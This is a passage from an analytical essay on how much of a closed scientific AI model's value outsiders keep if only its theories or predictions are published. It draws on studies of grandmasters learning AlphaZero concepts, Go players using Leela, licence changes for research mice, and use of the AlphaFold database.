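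Scientists have always worked with theories that need revision, and a published theory is still useful when it does. The 2025 paper itself describes scientific knowledge as provisional, limited to the best theories anyone has found so far. Jule Charney and the other meteorologists who made weather forecasting work improved a theory that had been public for decades, with no closed model to consult. Every scientist in the field can read a published theory, and they have experience and data that the developer lacks.

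People can revise theories, but the retained share depends on how quickly they do so compared with a hosted model, which varies with the cost of testing. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. They judge that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

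Suppose a biology experiment takes twelve months, and scientists need a month to revise the theory where a hosted model would need a day. Their cycle takes thirteen months instead of about twelve, so they complete 92% as many cycles as they would with the model. In program search, a test might take a minute. If people need a day to think of the next idea and the model needs a minute, the model completes about 720 cycles for each of theirs. Public models would speed up people working from the published theories, but the gap is large enough that the closed model could still stay ahead.

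Choosing the right experiments matters more when experiments are slow, so their slowness doesn't settle the matter in favour of publication. Suppose 1,024 theories are equally probable. An ideal yes-or-no experiment rules out half of those that remain, so ten experiments are enough to find the correct one. Researchers whose experiments each yield half as much information would need about twenty. At a year per experiment, they would take ten years longer, far more than they lose by taking a month to revise the theory. Bengio and colleagues intend to train a separate component to propose informative experiments, because there are too many possible experiments to list.

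A developer could also publish some of this guidance, as a plan that lists only the best next experiment after each possible sequence of results. For ten rounds of yes-or-no experiments, the plan would have 1,023 entries, which is short enough for a pamphlet. It would work until a laboratory got a result the plan didn't cover or lacked the equipment for the next step. A hosted model could then propose another experiment.

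## Controlled experiments: whether people can learn what a stronger model knows

The share of a Scientist AI's value that published theories can deliver depends on how well people can use them, which only experiments on people can measure. Nobody has run such an experiment with a Scientist AI. In the closest one, researchers extracted ideas from a closed model and taught them to chess champions. That experiment grew out of earlier thinking about how to learn from AI systems without deploying them.

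### Microscope AI

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes an approach called microscope AI. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data, inspect the network with interpretability tools (methods for working out what the numbers inside it represent), and use what they found to inform their own decisions. Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the inner workings of neural networks, explains the idea with Google Translate. Users normally get translations from it, but a microscope would let them look at the knowledge of languages that the system has absorbed.

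Like a microscope AI, a theories-only release would give people knowledge instead of answers. People would have to extract the theories from a microscope AI, whereas a Scientist AI would write them down itself. Olah thinks the extraction is possible. He compares it to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read, and accepts that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. An explanation that long could be entirely accurate and still be of little use to most readers.

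Hubinger asks whether microscope AI could be "anything but hopelessly uncompetitive". Olah mostly agreed that it would lose out to agents, which can act on what they know without a person studying it first. They saw a possible exception if one group of developers had a strong enough lead to use microscopes for a while. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger defines performance competitiveness as whether a finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. For example, even a very good grammar of two languages would not help someone who needs a contract translated tonight.

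This objection applies less to a developer that publishes a Scientist AI's theories, because the developer can still query its own model. But outsiders would be in the position of someone with a microscope.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; earlier version released as a preprint in October 2023) searched the program for chess ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

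AlphaZero picks its moves with a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search, which plays out possible continuations. The extraction had five steps:

1. The researchers collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to expect about 61% of the points in a match. An idea that only the stronger version had was probably one that AlphaZero learned late.
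2. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones that it had considered, and recorded the numbers inside the network at every move.
3. They looked for a list of weights, one for each number, that gave the preferred continuation a weighted sum at least as high as the worse one at every move. In symbols, *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for each move *t*, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the recorded numbers and *v* is the list of weights. If a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so they took the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of the weights at zero. That list is the concept.
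4. They checked whether a weaker program could learn the concept. They found other positions that met the same conditions, trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
5. They checked whether the concept was new to people, by trying to reconstruct it from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of those that were left.

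About 17 in every thousand candidates passed both checks. The method does not describe concepts in words, so the players received each concept as a set of puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In one puzzle, White has an attack on the king's side of the board, and most players would continue it. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

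Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried 12 to 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Share of the gap closed |
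|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 38% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 22% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 15% |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 29% |

The last column is a rough estimate of the retained share. A player who could query AlphaZero during the test would match its move every time, so the gap is the difference between the first score and 100%. Studying examples closed 29% of that gap. This figure is for puzzles chosen because they are hard for people, and for players already among the best in the world who studied for a few hours. They might have learned more with more time.

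### How much four players can show

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That error is too small to fit their counts. If 13 whole-number changes have that mix of rises and falls and add up to 11 puzzles, their standard error is at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is some evidence of learning, but much weaker.

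The grandmasters also had no control group. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they trained a second copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They ran no such comparison with people, so they can't tell how much of the players' gain came from the particular concepts. They note that studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with champions than with weaker players, because champions look for unusual ideas anyway.

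This doubt matters less for a theories-only release than for the study, because a grandmaster who learns from AlphaZero's examples to distrust a habit has still learned something from published material. Practice and luck are more serious problems, since either could raise the scores without any help from AlphaZero. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only a dozen puzzles per test, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

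The players also received worked examples rather than a theory, and had to find the common idea themselves. A written explanation might have taught them more, although Schut and colleagues doubt that words would have captured the concepts, since any description of a new chess idea tends to sound like an old idea. They suggest that future players could try out their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. That would be hosted access, and a study comparing players with and without it would measure how much it adds.

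In a small way, the study was a theories-only release. The researchers published every example position they used with the players but kept AlphaZero's code and games private. Outsiders can still use Lc0, an open-source reimplementation that competes at the highest level of computer chess.

How well the method would work elsewhere depends partly on whether a strong model's ideas resemble human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) recovered many human concepts from the network, even though it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reported a more mixed result for a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper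 layers that contribute more to its playing strength.

Olah guessed that networks' concepts would become clearer up to about human level and then turn alien. In Lomasov and colleagues' program, they had already begun to turn alien at grandmaster level. This is a problem for anyone trying to extract theories from a network. It is less of a problem for a Scientist AI, though people could also find its theories hard to absorb if they resemble nothing scientists already know.

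Chess also makes new knowledge unusually easy to verify, because a much stronger player can check the answers. Confirming a concept extracted from a biology model would take a laboratory experiment. Schut and colleagues think their method could be applied to other systems but did not try it on any.

### A live model against the open internet

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared people who could query a model with people who could only read. The randomised trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known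 genetic sequence.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters, or more than doubled it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group, depending on the statistical test.

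The models did seem to help people get further. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If novices with neither the internet nor a model would have failed every task, the internet alone delivered about 70% (1 ÷ 1.42) of the benefit of having both. The plausible range for that share is wide, from 38% to the whole benefit.

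The trial provides little evidence about new theories, because the models had learned mostly from the kind of published material that the other group could read. It measures what people gain by asking a model questions instead of searching for public knowledge. The work also required a lot of manual skill, and neither a theory nor an answer can replace watching someone do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

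Because the models tested were older, the results probably understate how useful querying would be now. In one task, participants had trouble getting accurate, specific answers, which should happen less with better models. But over the eight weeks, participants with the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Outsiders who complain about being locked out of a closed model may likewise overestimate what they are missing.

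### A conversation against a fixed text

The comparison that best isolates the effect of dialogue comes from research on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Some discussed political issues with a model that tried to change their minds, while others read a 200-word message written by the same model. This comparison varies only whether people could reply.

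Conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Each model's written message shifted opinions by about 7 points, which was 71% (1 ÷ 1.41) of the effect of conversation for GPT-4o and 66% (1 ÷ 1.52) for GPT-4.5.

Those shares probably understate what a fixed text can do. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, but most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. A longer text with more claims might have closed some of the gap, but they did not test one.

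They did test personalisation, by giving models information about the participant's views and, in some versions, about age, gender and politics. It added only 0.43 points on average. This seems to be weak evidence against tailored queries, because the information had little bearing on the strength of an argument. A reader's age, for example, rarely determines whether a tax policy is a good idea. Tailored queries may include more relevant information, such as test results that can determine whether a treatment is right for a patient.

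Changing an opinion is also very different from teaching a theory. The participants didn't have to solve a problem afterwards, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a student who is convinced may have learned something false. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained, but there is no reason to expect knowledge to fade at the same rate.

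These results can't show whether newer models would widen the gap between dialogue and text. GPT-4.5 had a larger advantage in conversation than GPT-4o, but the two figures come from separate experiments. Training also mattered at least as much as size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart, more than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

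### Measuring the retained share directly

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. Its second study coached debaters on the AI that had beaten them. A better experiment could use this design, which compares people who have studied a stronger model with the model itself, on the same task and with the same scoring.

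A developer could run the same kind of experiment on a Scientist AI's theories by randomly assigning researchers to three groups. All three would have the best public model. One group would also get the published theories, and another would get the theories and hosted access to the Scientist AI. If 30% of the group with only the public model solved a set of research problems, compared with 50% of the group with theories and 60% of the group with hosted access, publishing the theories would retain (50 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30), or 67%, of the gain from providing both.

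Such a trial would have to be large because the retained share is a ratio of two uncertain differences. With 100 researchers in each group, the 67% would have a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, and with 1,000 in each group, about 13 points. The developer could use fewer people by giving each of them many problems, as Schut and colleagues did with their grandmasters. It would still have to vet them, and it would need problems whose answers can be checked but are not yet public.

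## Natural experiments: research and play before and after access to a tool changed

Companies, governments and chance have sometimes changed who could use a tool or consult an expert while the published knowledge stayed the same. Economists call such events natural experiments. If people do much more after gaining access, or much less after losing it, publication alone probably leaves a lot of value out of reach. If the change is small, publication may already give them most of what they need.

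The people who gain access are not a random sample, so researchers usually compare their progress with that of similar people whose access did not change. If those who gained access improve by five points and the others by two, researchers attribute the three-point difference to the change in access. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

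### AlphaGo's games and the programs that followed

Professional Go players could study a superhuman program's games before they could use such a program. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, but DeepMind did not release it. Players had the moves from its public games and a scientific article about its algorithm. In May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The records included no reasons for the moves, which players debated heatedly.

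Meanwhile, other developers released programs that players could run themselves. Leela adopted an algorithm like AlphaGo's in February 2017, and the open-source Leela Zero came out that October. For any position, tools built on Leela Zero show the program's candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each one, and its predicted continuation. A player can enter a game she lost, try a different move and see how much it would have helped.

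Researchers measured the quality of play by having Leela Zero estimate the player's chance of winning after the move she made and after the move it would have chosen. The gap between the two estimates is zero if the moves are the same. Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during an official game, so a smaller gap suggests that they have learned something. The measure may favor players whose style resembles Leela Zero's, but it does track success, since the gap is smaller on average for winners' moves than for losers' moves.

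Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean Go professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.52 percentage points. This loss hardly changed in the nineteen months after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after the release of Leela Zero, almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves.

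Shin and colleagues used players on military service as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Conscripts can enter at most one tournament a month and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with AI. Their play stayed at about the same level throughout, while other players improved after October 2017.

An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), gives the sizes of these effects. While only AlphaGo's games were public, the loss from other players' moves fell by 0.076 points relative to the conscripts' (standard error 0.133). After the open-source programs arrived, it was 0.278 points lower than before AlphaGo, again relative to the conscripts' (standard error 0.094).

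Only the improvement with both the games and the programs (0.278 points) is clearly different from zero, and Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing the program's reasoning but not from seeing its moves alone. Their estimates are too imprecise to show that. The point estimates imply that the published games alone gave players 27% (0.076 ÷ 0.278) of the improvement they made with both. But the 95% confidence interval for the games alone runs from a worsening of 0.19 points to an improvement of 0.34, so the published games may have taught players nothing, or as much as the games and programs together.

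Military service also separates players from teachers, rivals and regular practice. To check whether this mattered, Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison for players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, and found no significant difference. The margin of error was about 0.18 points either way, so service could still have had a modest effect of its own.

### A larger sample with a weaker comparison

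Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games played by 1,241 professionals from several countries between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's February 2017 update, the average move lost 2.47 points. After the update, the average loss fell by 0.756 points, or 30.5%.

That figure has no comparison group, so it may include the effects of other changes in professional Go. Choi and colleagues also compared players under 27, who were more likely to take up the programs, with older players. The younger group improved by about 0.2 points more. Older players used the programs too, so this difference probably understates the programs' effect.

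| Study and comparison | What players had gained | Fall in average cost per move (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, other players against conscripts | AlphaGo's published games | 0.08 | −0.19 to 0.34 |
| Shin and colleagues, other players against conscripts | Published games and open-source programs | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.46 |
| Choi and colleagues, before against after February 2017 | Leela, then further games and programs | 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
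| Choi and colleagues, under 27 against older | The younger group's greater use of the programs | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

The narrow interval around 0.76 reflects the number of games and does not account for other causes. Choi and colleagues did rule out an earlier trend as the cause, since players had been improving by only 0.007 points per quarter before February 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, and according to Scientific American it found that the quality of decisions had stayed fairly uniform for 66 years before it began to climb. Such a sudden rise is unlikely to be a continuation of an old trend.

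Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals. Practicing with a program apparently helped players only if it was stronger than they were. If science is similar, experts who have lost access to a strong closed model would learn little about their own field from a public model with less expertise than they have.

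### Whether the gain came with the games or the programs

The timing favours the programs over AlphaGo's published games as the cause of the improvement, but not decisively. Choi and colleagues found no sign of improvement in the eleven months between AlphaGo's victory over Lee and Leela's update. But for most of that time, professionals had very few of AlphaGo's games to study. The largest set that DeepMind published, 50 games AlphaGo played against itself, came out three months after the update, so the period that Choi and colleagues count as "after" includes both the games and the programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* dates the arrival of superhuman AI to AlphaGo's victory, so it doesn't separate their effects either.

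The improvement also built up gradually. On the line that Choi and colleagues fitted to their data, the gain over the earlier trend rose from 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017 to 1.31 points by the end of 2019. Regular training with programs that kept correcting players would be expected to produce a steady rise like this. The rise would also fit players taking years to absorb the published games, but the conscripts' flat record makes that less likely, since they could more easily have seen a few dozen games than run a program.

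Even if the programs caused most of the gain, how they caused it matters for a theories-only release. Shin and colleagues credit the programs' reasoning, meaning the alternatives they considered and how they evaluated them. A developer could publish a good deal of that, and a Scientist AI's theories would explain more than a list of evaluations does. Players may instead have gained from asking about their own games and getting thousands of corrections, which a publication cannot provide. The account of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, fits both explanations. He said that he studied the programs' suggestions, reviewed other positions and prepared for opponents' likely moves.

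Go players never received a theory in words. AlphaGo's published games showed its moves without explaining them, and Leela's winning chances showed which move was better without giving a general reason. Published theories would therefore probably help more than the published games, which had a weak effect. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had somewhat better material, because researchers had grouped the examples by idea.

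Players also learned unevenly across the game. Shin and colleagues found little or no improvement from each player's 51st move to the 140th. In the study by Choi and colleagues, younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over a game's first 30 moves but only 0.050 over its first 180. That works out to about 0.02 points per move from move 31 to move 180, a tenth of the early gain. Openings recur, so players can study them in advance. Middle-game positions rarely repeat, and even unlimited access to a program at home did not teach players to handle them much better. If the questions put to a Scientist AI are like middle-game positions, its value lies in being available when someone has to make a decision, and neither a theory nor earlier access would replace that.

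As in the chess study, a player who could consult the program during a game would close the whole gap. Studying with the programs beforehand closed 30.5% of the gap in the opening, similar to the 29% for the chess grandmasters, although the two studies scored moves differently. The professionals had years with the programs and the grandmasters only a few hours, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

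The Go programs also came partly from published research. DeepMind withheld AlphaGo but published its method. Leela's developer used the kind of algorithm that DeepMind had described, and Leela's February 2017 update came out less than a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. Leela Zero followed the design of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. A developer that considered its Scientist AI too dangerous to open would presumably withhold the method too, so outsiders would have to wait longer for an equivalent.

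### Mice whose licence terms changed

Biologists have sometimes had published descriptions of a research tool for years without free use of the tool itself. A laboratory that breeds a new kind of research mouse publishes an article describing it. Anyone can read the article, but researchers need the mouse to test a new idea on it, and engineering one from scratch took at least 18 months in the 1990s. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied what happened when some of these mice suddenly became much easier for academics to get.

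The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on oncomice, which carry inserted genes that make them prone to cancer and other diseases, and on Cre-lox, a technique that lets researchers alter a gene in only one of a mouse's tissues. Very few institutions signed DuPont's licence, which required annual reports on a laboratory's progress, limited the sharing of mice between colleagues and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came out of the work.

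The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated new terms with DuPont for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Oncomice a year later. The new terms let academics use the mice free of charge under a simple licence and get them from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, while the published articles describing the mice stayed the same.

Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 articles, each introducing a particular mouse. About a tenth described Cre-lox mice or Oncomice. The rest, the comparison group, described mice that had been easy to get all along. Some had natural mutations, and others had a gene deleted by a technique on which the University of Utah held a patent it never enforced.

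Citations to the Cre-lox and Oncomouse articles rose significantly relative to the comparison group. Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the article before. The citing papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used more keywords that nobody had linked to that mouse before. The final version of the study (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found no fall in the creation of new mice, which easier access might have discouraged because laboratories could no longer expect to control who used them.

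The kind of research that grew depended on how hard the mice had been to get. Before 1998 no open repository stocked Cre-lox mice, and freeing them brought more citations in basic research journals. The Jackson Laboratory had supplied Oncomice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, so academics could already get them, but they risked a lawsuit, especially for applied work. Freeing those mice brought more citations in applied journals. A model that no outsider can query is more like a Cre-lox mouse before 1998, while a hosted model with strict terms of use is more like an Oncomouse.

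Murray and colleagues explain the new directions with a simple model. A project's practical next step succeeds with probability *p*, success is worth Π, and the researcher's wage is *w*. Academics choose their own work, and the researcher with the project wants to take that step only with probability α, so the project is worth α*p*Π − *w*. If openness lets someone else see the project and take the step with probability φ when the first researcher won't, its value rises to [α + (1 − α)φ]*p*Π − *w*.

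Suppose success has a 20% chance and is worth $10 million, the wage is $0.5 million, and the original researcher is equally likely to take the step or leave it. The project is then worth 0.5 × $2 million − $0.5 million = $0.5 million. If someone else takes the step in 40% of the cases where the original researcher leaves it, the chance that anyone takes it rises from 50% to 70%, and the project's value rises to $0.9 million. Publishing a theory also lets others take up an idea, but it raises φ very little if finishing the step requires answers from the closed model.

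The citation counts could overstate or understate the effect of access. Academics put off by DuPont's terms did other projects instead. If some of them used the comparison mice and later switched, the study counts their move as both a gain for the freed mice and a loss for the others, although the total amount of research may not have changed. But some academics already had the restricted mice through colleagues, so the study compares partial access with easy access. Outsiders with no access to a closed model might lose more.

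### Materials in open repositories

A similar question arises when a laboratory publishes a description of cells or other biological materials and later moves them into a public collection. A simple comparison would show that researchers cite the deposited materials more, but perhaps only because scientists deposit their best ones. To address this, Furman and Stern followed the same discoveries before and after access changed. Murray and colleagues, who used this approach in their study of mice, report that Furman and Stern found a significant positive effect on later research when repositories made key materials widely available.

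But a repository also keeps materials alive and can check that samples are correctly labeled, so scientists may trust results based on them more. Some of the gain may come from this added trust. A developer could partly build similar trust in its published theories by having independent laboratories test them before publication.

### When a collaborator dies

When an eminent scientist dies, the papers remain available, but nobody can ask their author anything. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found in *Superstar Extinction* that the output of such scientists' collaborators fell and did not recover. The collaborators therefore lost something that the papers did not replace, but they kept working, and most of what they could do evidently did not depend on continued access to the scientist.

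Besides answering questions, an eminent scientist brings in money, creates opportunities for collaborators and does part of the work on joint papers, so some of the fall after a death has nothing to do with lost knowledge. But the collaborators had already learned a great deal from the scientist in person that someone who had only read the papers would not know, so the fall may understate how much a colleague contributes overall.

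The closed model's developer would also keep publishing, since a Scientist AI could produce new theories every year without answering outside questions. A scientist's death ends their new ideas, so in this respect evidence from scientists' deaths overstates what outsiders would lose under a theories-only release.

### From a change in output to a retained share

These studies measure effects on different scales. The Go studies use winning chances per move, the mouse study counts citations, and the study of deaths counts collaborators' output. Comparing them requires converting each effect into a retained share. That share also depends on what people would have achieved with neither the published knowledge nor access.

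Output can fall only slightly after scientists lose access even when the retained share is small. Suppose a group of scientists produces 100 papers a year with a colleague's publications and advice, and 90 with the publications alone, a drop of 10%. If they would have produced only 50 without either, the publications account for 40 of the 50 extra papers, and the retained share is 80%. If they would have produced 85 without either, the publications account for only 5 of the 15 extra papers, and the share is 33%.

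The mouse and collaborator studies can't establish this baseline because every group in them had the published knowledge. Among the studies here, only the Go comparison comes close, because the conscripts had little chance to study either the games or the programs. The estimated share from that comparison is 27%, but the interval is too wide to be much use.

### A tool or a colleague

If a Scientist AI mainly serves as a tool, the mouse evidence is the better guide. A biologist who has read about a Cre-lox mouse still needs one to run an experiment. A laboratory that has a theory of protein binding but cannot compute the theory's predictions for its own protein may have to drop the project or spend months building a substitute. The losses would then fall mainly on newcomers and unfamiliar lines of work, and might be hard to notice because few people would know which projects never started.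 For some tools, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, the developer could publish the answers in bulk.

If Scientist AI mainly serves as a colleague who explains ideas and suggests directions, the deaths of eminent scientists are more relevant. Their collaborators lose something lasting but keep using what they have learned and what is in print. If that loss is small, it supports publishing the theories and keeping the model closed. But an eminent scientist has a limited circle of collaborators, while a hosted model could advise everyone in a field. If each user loses the same small amount, the retained share is the same for ten users as for a million, but the total loss is 100,000 times as large for the million.

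A Scientist AI would probably be both a colleague and a tool, and the balance would differ between subjects. If the model stayed closed, researchers who can work out the consequences of a theory themselves would mostly miss the colleague. In fields where each new sample requires a long computation, researchers would miss the tool, unless public models could do the computation for them. None of the mouse or repository studies had a close equivalent of those public models, since no machine in 1997 could produce a mouse from a published article.

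The studies also measure only part of the benefit. Citations and publications measure later research, and winning chances measure how well people play. If a doctor could no longer ask a hosted model about a patient, these measures would miss the loss because the answer would not have led to a paper. They would also miss the benefit to a patient whose doctor used a published theory without writing about it. It is therefore unclear whether counting both kinds of cases would raise or lower the retained share.

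## Biology and materials models whose predictions were published

Google DeepMind gave outsiders different levels of access to five of its scientific models, and these cases show how that access affects what outsiders do with published answers. DeepMind published the predictions of AlphaMissense and of GNoME, a model of crystals, but did not release the models. It published both the predictions and the model for AlphaFold 2. It first offered AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome as services that answered queries.

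| Model | What it predicts | What outsiders got first | What they have in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Shapes of proteins | Database of shapes, and the model | The same, with more entries |
| AlphaMissense | Harm from single changes to human proteins | Table of about 71 million predictions | Table |
| GNoME | Stable crystals | List of about 381,000 crystals | List |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules | Rationed server, no code | Server, plus code and weights for academics |
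| AlphaGenome | Effects of changes to DNA | Queries sent over the internet | Queries, plus weights for non-commercial use |

### Users of the AlphaFold database

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. According to the economists Hill and Stein in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), determining one shape in the laboratory can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, and biologists had done it for fewer than one in a thousand known proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released the model's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), opened a free database of 365,000 predicted shapes. A year later the database held more than 200 million.

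Far more people use the AlphaFold database than AlphaFold Server, DeepMind's free website where researchers submit their own molecules to AlphaFold 3. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) counted 4,501,953 users of the database's website. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reported over 3 million researchers in the same month, and EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reported 3.4 million in March 2026. The lower counts may leave out casual or repeat visitors. Hassabis and colleagues report that AlphaFold Server had made more than 8 million predictions for "thousands" of researchers.

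If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the database has had at least 300 users for every server user, and the average server user has run at least 800 predictions. Most people apparently needed only the published predictions, while a small group wanted many others.

The true ratio is probably less lopsided, because the server opened three years after the database and many people make custom predictions elsewhere. *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) describes a free tool that runs AlphaFold 2 on any sequence a user supplies, in a web browser or on their own machine. It can predict close to 1,000 shapes a day with one graphics processor. No public count includes the predictions that laboratories run privately. Phenix, a software package for working out molecular structures, has run 166,708 jobs on its own AlphaFold server.

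The number of users is also a poor measure of value, because a student who looks up one protein for an essay counts as much as a laboratory that builds a research programme on custom predictions.

### Effects on research

Hill and Stein measured the effect of AlphaFold's predictions on biology by comparing proteins that already had a shape from experiments with proteins that did not. Of about 570,000 proteins in a curated list, only 8% had an experimental shape before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those proteins but provided a good deal of structural information about the rest, which had none. After July 2021, research on the newly covered proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the 8%, and by more towards the end of the period. The count excludes papers that report a protein's structure, so it measures what other biologists did with the shapes.

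One of those papers came from the laboratory of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, which was studying how an egg protein called Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold gave her team the shape of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The team guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and then confirmed this by experiment.

As in the study of research mice, some laboratories may have switched from the comparison group. If so, the estimate overstates the total increase in research.

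Laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and researchers used AlphaFold's predictions to speed up the work. Crystallographers often work out a protein's shape from their measurements by starting from a similar known shape. Among proteins with no similar known shape, the share solved from a starting shape rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a digest of the study. By the end of the study period, over half of these structures started from an AlphaFold prediction.

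Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly covered proteins in the three years after the release, though the data are noisy and companies often keep such research private. They suggest that biologists have to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone can develop drugs that target them. Another possible reason is that the database gives only the protein's own shape, while chemists mainly want to know whether a particular molecule will stick to it.

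The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), an innovation policy research group, linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2 and estimated that 218,000 articles used it in their methods. DeepMind supported the work financially, but the group kept control of the methods and the report. Hassabis and colleagues highlight its finding that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. The group also found only a "moderate and mixed" effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research.

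The 40% increase and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be correct. The increase was among researchers who chose to use AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite work showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Some of those researchers would have submitted more structures anyway.

Neither evaluation separates the effect of the database from that of the model, because DeepMind released both in the same month. But Hill and Stein measured an increase in research on single, already catalogued proteins, which the database covers. A biologist could look up such a protein in seconds without any computing skill. Much of that increase would therefore probably have happened even if DeepMind had published the database but kept the model closed.

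### What the database left out

The AlphaFold Database left out viruses, so other groups ran the open model on viral proteins themselves. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* lists three resulting collections, the largest with more than 351,000 predicted structures, and the database's site now carries several outside collections. If the model had been closed, other groups could not have filled this gap until someone built a comparable system.

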